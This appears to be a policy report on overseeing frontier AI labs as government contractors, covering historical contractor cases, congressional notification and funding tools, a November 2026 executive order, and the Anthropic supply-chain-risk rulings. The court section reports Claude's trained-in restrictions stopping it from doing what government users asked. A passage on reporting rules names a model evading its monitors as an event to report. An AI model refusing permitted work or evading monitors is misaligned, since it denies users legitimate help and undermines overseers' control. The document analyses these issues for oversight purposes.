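Vance and the CIA's new director ended the deadlock in August 1965. They created an executive committee made up of themselves and the president's science adviser, and the defense secretary would decide if the committee could not agree. The CIA would develop the camera, and the Air Force would generally develop the rest. McMillan complained that the agreement weakened the NRO and mostly set up procedures for more negotiation. Relations improved anyway, perhaps partly because McMillan and the CIA's previous director had both left by October.

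### The Pentagon's JEDI contract

In July 2019 the Pentagon was about to choose between Amazon and Microsoft for a cloud computing contract called JEDI, worth up to $10 billion over a decade. Oracle, which the Pentagon had eliminated, had already protested to Congress's audit office and then sued. It lost both challenges, the second on July 12.

Six days later, President Trump said his administration would take "a very long look" at the contract. Companies no longer competing for it had complained, and Republican lawmakers had taken their own concerns directly to him, according to *Lawmakers to Trump* (Superville and O'Brien, 2019). Other lawmakers urged him not to delay, so Congress gave him no single position to follow.

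The Pentagon awarded the JEDI contract to Microsoft in October 2019. Amazon sued, arguing that Trump's hostility to its founder had influenced the decision, and a judge halted the work in February 2020. The Pentagon's inspector general could not establish whether the White House had interfered, because the White House limited what witnesses could say. The Pentagon canceled JEDI in July 2021 and split a replacement contract among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in 2022.

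Complaining to the president was lawful, and he had authority over the Pentagon. The episode is suspicious because bidders pursued the same goal through politics after they had lost under the purchasing rules and, in one case, in court. But Amazon's lawsuit did more to stop the contract than their complaints did, so the complaints don't fully explain Oracle's eventual share.

### Conditions for success

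A contractor should find it easier to play principals against each other when it has a skill that is hard to replace, a second principal has its own money, the principals keep secrets from one another, and nobody can settle disputes quickly. The five cases met these conditions to varying degrees.

| Case | Hard to replace? | Second body with money? | Bodies hid work from each other? | Slow to settle? | Result |
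|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second laboratory | Yes | Yes | Little | No; months | A new laboratory |
| Rickover | Yes | Yes | No | No; he held both posts | Submarines, and long personal control |
| Nuclear aircraft | Partly; two engine makers | Yes | Little | Yes; 15 years | Steady funding, no aircraft |
| Itek | No; the CIA had a backup | Yes | Yes | Yes; well over a year | Lost the CIA's project |
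| JEDI's losing bidders | No | No | No | Yes; two years | Delay, and a later share for Oracle |

Teller and Rickover got most of what they wanted, and both had rare skills and a second sponsor that could pay. Itek had a second sponsor but no rare skills, and the CIA replaced it within days. A second source of money seems nearly essential for starting or keeping a project.

Stopping someone else's project takes much less. JEDI's losing bidders could gain from delay alone, and to get a delay they needed only a president willing to listen to them.

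Secrecy did not help Itek, and Teller and Rickover mostly did without it. Secrecy may do more to hide this behavior than to help it succeed. But five well-known cases cannot prove that, because a contractor that deceived two secretive agencies and was never caught would not appear in either agency's history.

### Frontier labs in 2026

AI labs are hard to replace, but only for a while. The Pentagon slowly replaced Anthropic for most of its classified work, but the NSA's reported use of Mythos Preview suggests that the agency had no equally good substitute for finding software flaws. A lab is probably most tempted to exploit a rivalry in the months after it releases a model that nobody else can match.

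Many agencies have money to spend on AI, and the labs also have commercial customers, whereas Itek had no large source of income outside government. A lab with commercial revenue can refuse one agency without finding another to protect it. This revenue weakens the government's control but also gives the lab less reason to play agencies against each other. A full national project, in which the state paid for most of the work, would reverse both effects.

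Secrecy between principals has increased. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret measures* that in August the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures while lawmakers attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc." The November order adds to the imbalance because it makes contractors tell the White House about congressional inquiries, while Congress does not learn what the White House and the labs have arranged.

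The last condition held for most of the year, since the president left the dispute over Anthropic unsettled.

None of this means the labs took advantage. Anthropic had a legal right to sue, and its April meeting at the White House was an appeal to the Pentagon's superior, though the meeting left the designation in force. The NSA's use of Mythos is harder to classify. If the defense secretary's office knew about it and tolerated it during the phase-out, Anthropic was serving a client openly. If the company and the NSA hid it from the secretary, they were helping each other get around his decision. An investigator could settle this by finding out when his office first knew.

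OpenAI's and Google's accounts may be inconsistent, because both companies accepted "all lawful purposes" yet say they kept Anthropic's two limits. Both statements can be true if the contracts or existing laws contain those limits. The accounts would conflict if a company told the Pentagon that the limits had no force and told legislators that they did. A committee with the contracts and the negotiating emails could check this fairly quickly.

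OpenAI's early sharing of its models with the government so far looks like cooperation with one principal that doesn't undermine another. It would look more like playing one against the other if OpenAI later cited the executive branch's approval as a reason not to answer a congressional committee's questions about those models. The same distinction applies to the technology companies that signed the White House accord in September. They can legally lobby for cooperation instead of regulation, but using the accord to avoid a duty imposed by Congress would be playing the White House against Congress.

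Investigators can also look at donations. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lawmaker warns intelligence contractors' Trump ballroom donations may be scrutinized* that Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants to examine whether intelligence contractors' gifts toward Trump's White House ballroom were tied to contracts or access. A gift alone proves little, so investigators would need to find a decision that went in a donor's favor, preferably one that another agency had opposed.

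Public evidence does not clearly show any frontier lab playing principals against each other in 2026. The closest case is the NSA's use of Mythos. But public evidence is a poor guide to secret contracts, where this behavior would be easiest to hide.

### When principals set labs against each other

Governments can also exploit the rivalry between labs, as when Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns. A lab can't easily check such a claim because its competitors' negotiations are confidential. The Pentagon also had real alternatives, as its later agreements with OpenAI and Google showed.

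This kind of competition weakens the first condition for success by making each lab easier to replace. The CIA could continue after Itek left because it already had Perkin-Elmer under contract. But a principal has to pay for a backup in advance, and Perkin-Elmer, which had received less support than Itek, had a lot of lost time to make up.

A second laboratory can also try what the first has neglected. Hacker writes that inexperienced designers at Livermore reworked ideas that Los Alamos had passed over. Their early failures were one drawback, and they took several years to become a serious rival.

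Such competition can do harm when it involves safety limits. If one lab refuses to let its model control weapons without human approval and another allows it, a department that wants fewer limits can give the second lab the work, and other labs will notice. Officials who want to keep a limit therefore have to require it of every bidder, instead of leaving each lab to defend it alone.

Competition between labs is also less useful when each rival agency has its own favorite. McMillan preferred Kodak's camera, and the CIA backed Itek's and then Perkin-Elmer's. In July 1965 a panel of presidential science advisers found no technical basis for choosing among the three companies' designs and recommended funding all three for three more months. Perkin-Elmer won the camera contract in October 1966, more than a year after the CIA and the Pentagon agreed on who would be in charge of it.

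## Checking what the legislature can see and refuse to fund

Congress can demand information and refuse funding to control a project it does not run. It needs the information first, because members can't cut a program they don't know about. During the Second World War, Congress funded the atomic bomb although almost none of its members knew about it.

### Paying for the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project's first money came from funds that Congress had given the president for emergencies. As costs grew, the Army began funding the project from broad wartime accounts such as "Engineer Service" and "Expediting Production." Members of Congress voted on lump sums for war construction and could not tell from the figures whether the money would build a uranium plant or a barracks. By the end of 1945 the project had cost nearly $2 billion.

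A few members noticed. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation of waste in war production, asked about a huge plant in Washington State. War Secretary Henry Stimson persuaded him to drop the matter. The Army later decided it needed protectors in Congress, so in February 1944 Stimson and two colleagues told three House leaders about the bomb, and four senators heard the same in June. The seven helped get the funding passed without debate. Representative Albert Engel, who sat on the House Appropriations Committee, kept asking questions, and in the spring of 1945 the Army let him and four colleagues tour the facilities at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

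Those leaders had consented to the project, but they were hardly overseeing it. Everything they knew came from the Army, and they could not ask an independent physicist whether the plan made sense. They could only trust the Army or risk exposing the program in wartime.

### A committee with a right to know

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave Congress a much stronger position. It created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, and required the new AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities. The commission therefore had to provide information without being asked, and do so while decisions could still be changed.

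In 1954 Congress placed the same duty on the Pentagon for its own atomic work. The committee could send bills to the floor of both chambers, which joint committees normally cannot do. By 1963 Congress could not appropriate any money for the AEC without first having legislation from the committee. The committee had a cleared staff and secure files, so its members did not have to rely on memory after a secret briefing.

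The committee did not always use its right to information. In its early years it chose not to learn how many bombs the country had, partly because members feared a leak. It also became an advocate for the programs it oversaw, and its members backed both Teller's second laboratory and the nuclear-powered aircraft. Congress abolished the committee in 1977 and divided its work among several others, in part because critics thought it was too close to the industry.

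A similar committee for AI would remove some of the free-riding that occurs when many committees share a subject. But the legislators who volunteer for it may be those who most want the project to succeed, or who represent places where the project spends money.

### Who hears about secret work now

The National Security Act still requires intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed." Separate rules apply to special access programs and to covert action, which the law defines as an effort to influence events abroad while hiding the US role.

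| Kind of work | Who in Congress hears of it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary intelligence activity | Both intelligence committees | Continuously, including significant activities still in planning |
| Covert action | Both intelligence committees; in extraordinary circumstances, eight leaders | Normally before it begins; otherwise "in a timely fashion," with reasons |
| Pentagon special access program | The defense committees | At least 30 days before it begins, then every year |
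| The same, with normal reports waived | The chair and senior minority member of each defense committee | On the same dates |
| Unclassified civilian contract | Nobody automatically, unless a particular law requires a report | Whenever that law specifies |

The president must first approve a covert action in a written document called a finding. If the action is especially sensitive, the president may share the finding with only eight leaders in Congress: each party's leader in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The president must then explain why and give the other committee members a general description.

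Training an AI model in secret is not a covert action, but using it to sabotage a foreign lab's data center while hiding the US role might be one if the CIA did it. The same attack by the military could count as a military cyber operation, which the Pentagon would generally have to report to the defense committees within 48 hours. So which members of Congress learn what the model did can depend on which agency used it, and there may be no single committee that sees the whole pattern of its use.

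The last row of the table matters most for a project at the Department of Energy. The department is the most open of the likely hosts, but no general law requires it to keep a committee fully and currently informed about a civilian AI system. An alarming test result could reach Congress months late without anyone breaking a rule. Congress could add this requirement with one sentence in the law that funds the project, preferably with a list of events that the department must report within days, such as the theft of model weights or a model that evades its monitors.

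Members who receive a secret briefing can question officials, write to the president or change the program's budget in a classified part of a spending bill. They cannot veto the program, because the National Security Act expressly does not require the committees' approval to start an intelligence activity. They may also be unable to judge what they hear. After a 2003 briefing on a secret NSA surveillance program, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Vice President Cheney that he could not evaluate it because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. A senator assessing a frontier model's safety results without staff would probably have the same trouble.

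The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say on the floor, so a member could reveal a dangerous program there. But the chamber could punish the member, and the executive branch would probably share less with the committee afterward, which makes floor disclosure a poor basis for routine oversight, though it could be used in an emergency.

### The November 2026 order on contractors

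When a department is reluctant to give a committee information, the committee can ask the department's contractor instead. President Trump made this harder on November 20, 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14438. The White House's *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (2026) bases the order partly on a federal property law that lets presidents set purchasing policy. ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026) reported that the order affects tens of thousands of businesses.

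Contractors must immediately report congressional requests to both the White House and the agency that holds the contract, and must coordinate their answers with both. The reporting rule covers requests about contractors' communications with officials and, according to Inquisitr's *Trump orders contractors to notify White House before responding to Congress* (2026), requests that were already pending. Either office can tell a contractor to withhold communications that the office considers covered by executive privilege, the president's power to keep some deliberations confidential.

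If a company disobeys, agencies must consider canceling its contracts or suspending or barring it from new ones, but they do not have to impose any of these penalties. The same duties apply to subcontractors, and agencies are to hold the main contractor responsible for them. In an AI project, the subcontractors could include the cloud company that hosts the model and the outside testers the lab hires to check it. If a committee asked one of those testers for an independent opinion of the model, the tester might also have to call the White House first.

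The order also covers contractors that earn almost nothing from the government. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for a nominal dollar, and a company that sells to the government at that price is still a contractor.

#### The case for the order

Trump mainly argues that privilege belongs to the president, so a company should not be able to waive it by handing over a document before the White House has seen the request. Will (2026), in *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*, quotes the order's warning that without confidentiality, agencies would be "chilled from sharing sensitive information with contractors." Officials would then use contractors less or tell them less, which could make the work worse. According to the order, a single coordinated response would also save money, because the company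 and the government would otherwise pay for separate legal strategies over the same documents.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had already concluded, in an opinion dated August 10, 2026, that executive privilege can protect the president's communications with people outside the government. According to Gibson Dunn's *DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Memo on Executive Privilege* (2026), the communications must relate to official presidential decisions, involve or reflect contact with the president or his direct advisers, and be confidential.

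Those conditions are fairly narrow for an AI lab. A confidential memo to the president's science adviser about whether to halt a training run could meet all three. A monthly test report to a program manager at the Energy Department probably could not, since neither the president nor a close adviser takes part. The department might claim another kind of privilege for its internal deliberations, but the August opinion would not support that claim much. The order still requires the lab to report requests for both documents and lets officials decide which one the lab must withhold.

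#### The case against it

The procurement law specialist Jessica Tillipman told Will that the order is "clearly unconstitutional." Tillipman (2026) writes in *Trump’s new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress’ oversight authority* that companies face a choice between a threat to their existence now and contempt proceedings later. Ahdout (2026), in *Congressional Oversight, Federal Contractors, and the Specter of an Executive Order*, also sees a risk of contempt for companies that deny Congress information.

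Congress's power to investigate comes from its power to legislate, and an executive order cannot repeal it. Trump accepts that Congress may seek information for a valid legislative purpose, but only if that purpose does not intrude on core executive functions. If the White House decides what counts as an intrusion, it controls investigations of itself. Courts have traditionally weighed the two branches' needs in such disputes, and neither branch has the final word.

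*Silence for Sale* (EMC², 2026), a personal newsletter, raises several further objections of uneven strength, the best of which concerns the penalty. Federal purchasing rules let agencies bar a company to protect the government from irresponsible suppliers, but not to punish the company. A company that obeyed a subpoena could argue that it had acted responsibly. The argument is weaker against cancellation, because the government can end most federal contracts for its own convenience.

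The newsletter also cites the conviction of Peter Navarro, a former Trump adviser who ignored a congressional subpoena and claimed privilege. The comparison is imperfect because the court found no good evidence that the president had invoked privilege for Navarro, while a contractor under the new order could have written instructions from the White House.

The whistleblower statute that EMC² cites protects a contractor's employees from reprisal when they report waste, fraud or abuse to members of Congress, and the president can't cancel it by order. But as Tillipman points out, it does not protect the company itself from losing a contract for answering a committee. An engineer who reports a concealed safety failure to a committee may therefore have more legal protection than a chief executive who sends that committee the test results showing the failure.

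#### Replies so far

Representative Robert Garcia, who expects to lead the House Oversight Committee in January, called the order a "blatant attack" on Congress's constitutional right to conduct oversight. He had already asked members of Trump's family and senior officials to preserve documents. White House counsel Will Scharf replied that Democrats were not yet in the majority and could not compel anyone, ABC News reported. The same week, Scharf told agencies to get White House approval before agreeing to appear before Congress. Committees therefore have to go through the White House whether they ask the department or the contractor.

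An early test of the order may come from outside AI. Oracle executives testified to two congressional committees about veterans' health records shortly before the order, and Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, is due to testify on December 10. If he declines to discuss Oracle's exchanges with officials, the committee could learn whether he is following an instruction under the order or only his lawyers' advice. OMB must also write guidance for agencies on how contractors comply, which could make the order narrower or harsher in practice.

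#### How a lab is likely to respond

A contractor faces a more immediate threat from the executive branch than from Congress. An agency can end a contract within days. Contempt of Congress is a crime, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it is unlikely to charge a company for obeying the president. A committee can sue instead, but the case may take years. A later administration could still prosecute, since the time limit for prosecuting most federal crimes is five years. Most companies that depend on federal work will probably obey the White House first and negotiate with Congress afterward.

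A committee can make it safer for the lab to cooperate by issuing a subpoena instead of sending a letter. The lab may decline a letter, but a subpoena gives it a legal duty to cite as its reason for cooperating. The committee can also ask for facts instead of correspondence, such as test scores, incident logs and records of computing use. These are the lab's own records, and they seem unlikely to reveal the president's deliberations if nobody prepared them for the White House. If the lab withholds anything, the committee should demand a list of the documents and the name of the official who told the lab to withhold them.

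Congress can also examine a project through its audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Pentagon's flexible prototype agreements generally must include a clause letting GAO examine the company's records if they provide for payments above $5 million. Agency heads can waive the clause, but they have to tell Congress. Reviewers should check whether the contract includes it before a dispute begins.

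### Safety arrangements outside any contract

The White House's secret safety work with AI companies is harder for Congress to oversee than an ordinary contract. If no money changes hands, the arrangement does not appear in any budget. If it is not an intelligence activity or a special access program, none of the rules for notifying Congress apply either. A 1972 law requires the executive branch to send Congress the text of its agreements with foreign governments, but no general equivalent covers agreements with companies.

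When legislators ask for a briefing, the White House can refuse, or it can send an official who describes the arrangements but leaves no documents. An oral briefing may reassure a member, but it doesn't let a committee compare what the White House promised with what a lab later did. For that, the committee needs at least a written record of which companies are involved, what each agreed to do, who checks, and what happens if a company stops.

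Publishing how labs stop a model from helping hackers could help someone get around the safeguards. That risk justifies briefing a cleared committee in private, as agencies routinely do with weapons designs, but it doesn't justify keeping the information from every committee. Under the November order, a lab with any federal contract would also have to report a request about these arrangements to the White House, which made them.

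### Refusing money, or releasing it in parts

The Constitution bars the government from spending money that Congress has not appropriated. Control over funding gives Congress more power than asking questions does, because if Congress does nothing, officials get no new money. Appropriations usually last for one year, though research money often lasts for two or more. Congress can also provide money outside the annual bills. The tax and spending law of July 2025 gave the Energy Department $150 million for AI models built on scientific data, and the majority passed it without votes from the other party.

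Members who like most of a project will refuse to cut off all its funding, so Congress more often withholds part of the money until it gets what it asked for. Staff call this a fence. In December 2025 Congress withheld a quarter of the defense secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon supplied some overdue reports and unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. The sum was small, but it affected the person who could release the material.

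A fence around an AI project works best if it depends on something Congress can check, such as whether its committees have received the outside testers' full report. A fence that lasts "until the secretary certifies that the system is safe" leaves the judgment to the department that wants to deploy the system. Congress can require an agency to report and then wait 30 days, but under a 1983 Supreme Court decision it can't require a committee's approval for the next step. To stop the project after reading the report, Congress has to pass a law.

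Congress used its powers to demand information and to refuse funding against Total Information Awareness, a program at the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The program was meant to search enormous collections of personal records for signs of terrorism. After journalists and civil liberties groups raised concerns, Congress voted in February 2003 to block the program's funding unless the administration explained its purpose, cost and effect on privacy within 90 days. The administration's report, delivered in May, renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness. Congress was not persuaded, and in September it ended the funding and closed the DARPA office responsible.

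But a classified part of the same law allowed some of the tools to continue for foreign intelligence. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported that major pieces had moved to a research office at the NSA under new names. This looks like one principal continuing work that another had stopped, but some members of Congress had agreed to it. The public vote ended DARPA's role and much of the public's ability to see the program, while the committees with access to the classified text kept the parts they wanted. When Congress cuts an AI project, an outsider can't conclude from the public bill alone that the work has ended.

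A ban on spending can also reach activities that cost very little. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA and the White House science office from using appropriated money for bilateral cooperation with China without specific permission. The ban covers officials' salaries and travel as well as grants. A similar ban would work against a dollar-a-year AI contract, because the officials who use the chatbot are on the payroll. The science office still met Chinese officials in 2011, after the Justice Department advised that the ban could not limit the president's diplomacy. GAO later found that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the meetings, but nobody went to prison.

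### When the president will not spend

Congress has less success in making a president spend money. Suppose it gives a national AI project an extra $500 million for independent safety testing, which the president considers a waste. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, he can ask Congress to cancel the money, and he can withhold it for 45 days while Congress is in session. If Congress doesn't agree, he must release it. He can delay other money for practical reasons, such as a late building permit, but not because he dislikes the policy.

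This law has a gap at the end of the budget year. In late August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid. Fewer than 45 days remained in the budget year, so much of the money would expire before the waiting period ended. GAO has long considered this maneuver illegal. On September 26, four days before the budget year ended, the Supreme Court let the administration keep about $4 billion frozen while the case continued, reasoning in part that the private groups that had sued probably could not enforce the 1974 act.

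Safety testing is vulnerable to the same tactic. A president can use the money for computing power and let the money for inspectors expire, leaving a project quite different from the one Congress approved. Congress can reduce the risk by making the testing money available for several years, or by barring the department from spending the computing money until it has signed the testing contract.

The 1974 act allows the head of GAO to sue for the release of withheld money. In November 2026 Trump nominated Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director, for the job's 15-year term, Government Executive reported. Ueland says he would oversee the administration he helped to run, but he comes from the office that withholds the money. The president can shape GAO through this appointment even though he can't remove its head afterward.

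### Labs that can do without the money

Defense contractors such as shipbuilders usually fear Congress because they have few other buyers, but the largest AI labs earn tens of billions of dollars a year from private customers. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualized revenue above $20 billion at the end of 2025, and the industry has grown quickly since. The full $200 million of OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon contract, if paid in a single year, would have equaled 1 percent of that figure. The entire sum that the Energy Department offered for Genesis proposals in March 2026 would have equaled about 1.5 percent.

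A lab of this size can lose its federal contracts and keep building the same models. Cutting them would harm the government first, because agencies would lose the tools and perhaps the staff who test those tools. Congress could easily weaken its own oversight by cutting the account that pays for inspection.

The same arithmetic weakens the November order, because a company that gets 1 percent of its income from agencies has less reason to defy a subpoena for their sake than one that gets 90 percent. But the White House has more influence than these percentages suggest, because a lab that disobeys it risks much more money than its contracts are worth. Besides losing those contracts, the lab might expect an export letter or trouble with a permit, and Anthropic's private customers became nervous when the Pentagon excluded it.

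If the state paid a lab $30 billion a year for a full national project and private customers paid it another $20 billion, Congress could remove 60 percent of the lab's income. Few managers would ignore a committee that threatened to do so. But a cutoff might leave the lab with a trained model and enough private money to continue. Unless the contract specifies who keeps the model weights when funding ends, the project could continue without supervision after Congress stops paying for it.

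Private money can also support work that Congress has declined to fund. The law generally bars agencies from accepting free labor or adding outside money to their budgets, because either would let them escape the limits Congress has set. One exception is the Pentagon's authority to accept gifts, which it used during the October 2025 shutdown to take $130 million from a private donor toward soldiers' pay. That was a tiny part of the payroll, but a lab could donate computing time worth far more. The law that creates a national project should specify whether the host department may accept such gifts and require it to report each one.

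If a lab doesn't need federal money, Congress has better tools than its budget. It can pass a law that requires outside testing or forbids certain uses, which would bind the lab whether or not it has a contract. It can also attach conditions to things that money can't easily buy, such as classified data and federal land for data centers. These steps are slower than refusing an appropriation, which only requires Congress to do nothing. The president can veto a law, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

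### Equity stakes

A government that owns part of a lab can influence it even if the lab doesn't need government contracts. But Trump's suggestion that the government might take stakes in leading labs raises the questions of whether Congress must approve the purchase and who would exercise the rights that come with the shares.

Recent deals suggest that a president can often act without a new vote in Congress. In August 2025 the government acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, paying mostly with money Congress had already set aside as grants to the company. The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so it gained less control than the size of its stake implies.

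The US Steel deal two months earlier gave the government more control. As a condition of letting a Japanese company buy US Steel, the administration obtained a "golden share," a single share that gives the president a veto over decisions such as closing certain plants or moving the headquarters. The government paid nothing for the share, so Congress could not have stopped the deal by refusing an appropriation.

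A golden share in an AI lab could let the president block a sale, a move abroad or perhaps a change in safety policy. It would give the executive branch more control over the lab without giving Congress any more. If the government held ordinary shares, it would profit when the lab sold more, and officials deciding whether to delay a model would know that a delay would lower the value of a public asset.

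Congress keeps some control over the proceeds. Dividends and money from any shares the government sells normally go to the Treasury, and the host department can't spend them without an appropriation. A separate law forbids agencies to create or acquire a corporation to act as an agency unless Congress has authorized it, but a minority stake probably falls outside that law. Congress would do better to settle in advance who may vote the shares, which committees see the agreement and whether the president must report before using a veto.

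### Pending bills and the change of control in January

The defense policy law for 2026, passed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, including systems that match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and to report to Congress by the end of January 2027. The report will go to committees with new chairs. If it is late or empty, they will have an obvious reason to withhold some funding until they receive an adequate one.

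The bipartisan Senate bill of October 2026 on reporting by large AI contractors is still a proposal and binds no company. If it doesn't pass before the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. They could also try to add its text to the defense policy bill for 2027, which is the usual way for a small defense measure to become law.

Readers need to check which version of that bill a report describes. An AI provision in the House or Senate text has no legal force until both chambers pass the same wording and the president signs it, and negotiators often remove provisions before then. Some instructions to the Pentagon appear only in the committee reports that accompany the bill. These are not law either, but agencies usually follow them because the same committees write next year's bill.

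In January the Democrats will chair every committee in both chambers. The chairs control hearings, and in most House committees they can issue subpoenas without Republican consent. Garcia's requests to preserve documents have no legal force now, but he could follow them with subpoenas within weeks. Himes, the senior Democrat on House Intelligence, would be the natural choice to chair that committee and could pursue his questions about the ballroom donations. The new Senate majority can also refuse to confirm nominees, including Ueland if the present Senate has not voted on him by then.

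The eight leaders who hear about the most sensitive covert actions will still include four from each party, because each pair has one member from the majority and one from the minority. The notification rules do not change either, so a Democratic chair will learn about a waived special access program on the same terms as their Republican predecessor and have the same trouble discussing it with colleagues.

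Control over money will shift more slowly. Any spending bill the old Congress finishes for the current budget year will stay in force until September 30, 2027, unless Trump signs a change. The first full budget Democrats write will begin on October 1. They can refuse to fund a project, but they can't easily force Trump to pay for inspectors, and they don't have the two-thirds majorities needed to impose rules on the labs over his veto. For most of 2027, a committee that wants to know what a lab is doing will depend on its subpoenas and on how the lab weighs them against instructions from the White House.

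## Judging what the courts can and cannot settle

A lab that objects to an agency's decision can sue without waiting for Congress. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts on March 9, 2026. The California court ruled on August 27 that the government had illegally punished the company. On September 25, the court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon could lawfully keep the company's models out of its systems.

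### How a contract dispute reaches a judge

The nature of the complaint determines the court.

| Complaint | Who can bring it | Where | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency owes money or broke the contract | The contractor | A board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims | Usually money |
| An agency ran an unfair competition | A bidder with a direct stake in the award | GAO or the Court of Federal Claims | A new decision or competition |
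| An official broke a statute or the Constitution | Anyone the action injured | A federal district court | An order blocking or canceling the action |
| An agency excluded a supplier under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | The supplier, within 60 days of notice | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington | An order canceling the exclusion |

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes. Congress sent all challenges under section 4713 to the D.C. Circuit, while Anthropic could challenge the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 in an ordinary district court.

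Judges usually review an agency's decision on the documents that officials had when they made it, which stops officials from inventing better reasons afterward. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Under Secretary Michael's four-page memo contained the government's entire rationale, although he wrote it three days after Hegseth announced the designation. Judges can consider other evidence if a company claims that officials violated the Constitution or acted in bad faith. Lin therefore considered Michael's March 4 email about being "very close" to a deal, which she also took as evidence that the stated reason was a pretext.

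A judge then asks whether the decision was reasonable and properly explained, and can uphold it even if a different one might have been better. Judges are especially reluctant to second-guess predictions about national security, such as whether Anthropic might sabotage a model. But they decide for themselves what a statute means, including whether its wording allows a supplier that openly refuses a contract term to count as a saboteur. A lot therefore depends on whether they treat a question as one about a prediction or one about the statute's meaning.

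### Two definitions of supply chain risk

Congress passed the first statute, now section 3252, in 2010 because it worried that a global electronics industry left military systems open to attack. The statute defined a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" might sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or "otherwise subvert" it, at any stage from design to maintenance, to spy on it or interfere with its use. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the attackers as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements."

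Section 4713 dates from 2018, and civilian agencies can use it too. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, calls it rarely used. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) quotes the section's definition, which covers the danger that "any person" might sabotage an information technology product, or "maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it. The person's purpose must be to surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate the product or the information on it.

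Like section 3252, it requires a written finding that no milder measure is reasonably available. The agency must also give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before deciding. An agency head who finds an urgent national security need can act first and hear the supplier later, as Hegseth did.

### Where the judges disagreed

| Question | California court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
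| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No; the law covers covert acts, and nothing suggested that Anthropic planned any | Yes; the limits it builds into Claude might stop the model from working as the military needed |
| Did the government punish it for speech? | Yes | No; the Pentagon acted because the company refused an essential contract term |
| Did it get a fair hearing? | No; notice should have come first | Yes; prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
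| Result | Designation canceled | Exclusion upheld |

The two courts saw some of the same events differently. The D.C. Circuit majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin found that one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, was minor. The agency had been using the commercial model instead of the government version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

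The majority also relied on a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. Lin found only that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use in a conversation with a software vendor. Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it.

The majority's best point is that Claude might refuse a lawful order that no contract forbids, because Anthropic trains it to follow a written set of principles that the company calls a constitution. Anthropic's two limits on military use, by contrast, were contract terms, and Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. Lin's answer on training was that the Pentagon tests each model before using it and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than similar models. If trained-in refusals are enough to make a supplier a risk, section 4713 probably covers every major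 AI lab, because they all train their models to refuse some requests.

Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in Washington, read section 4713 narrowly, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). In her view, Congress was worried about hostile states, not contractors that openly enforce their own terms. A common rule of interpretation supports her, since judges often read a general phrase such as "otherwise manipulate" in light of the specific words before it, which here include "sabotage" and "maliciously." The government can reply that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 even though it already had a law about adversaries. But those words only widen the group of people who can pose a risk, and do not make an open refusal a form of sabotage.

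On free speech, the courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin asked whether it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms quietly. The two limits had been in place for two years, but no one in the government suggested the company was a danger until the dispute became public. The D.C. Circuit majority saw the government as a customer reacting to a supplier's refusal. The courts may have disagreed partly because they reviewed different measures. Lin also reviewed a government-wide ban and an order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic. Punishment is easier to infer from measures that broad than from an exclusion limited to the Pentagon's own supply chain.

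Lin found no emergency that could excuse acting before a hearing. The Pentagon controlled when it installed new models, and Anthropic could have corrected Michael's mistaken belief about backdoors if he had asked. She drew on the D.C. Circuit's August 18 ruling that the Pentagon should have notified the technology company Hesai before listing it as a Chinese military company. Five weeks after that ruling, a panel of that court accepted notice after the fact for an American company, perhaps because section 4713 expressly allows it in urgent cases.

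### Why both rulings can stand

The rulings concern different legal acts. Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that each designation rested on a separate statute. Neither the D.C. Circuit nor a district court in California has to follow the other's rulings.

The Pentagon can obey both rulings by excluding Anthropic under section 4713 alone, but it can't revive Hegseth's order barring contractors from unrelated dealings with the company. MeriTalk reported that Lin also ruled against eight other agencies, including the Treasury, that had issued final orders ending their use of Anthropic's products.

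The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile because they concern the same officials in the same few weeks. If the appeals court above Lin agreed with her, two appeals courts would disagree about whether the government had retaliated, and the Supreme Court would be more likely to take the case.

### The rehearing request and the California appeal

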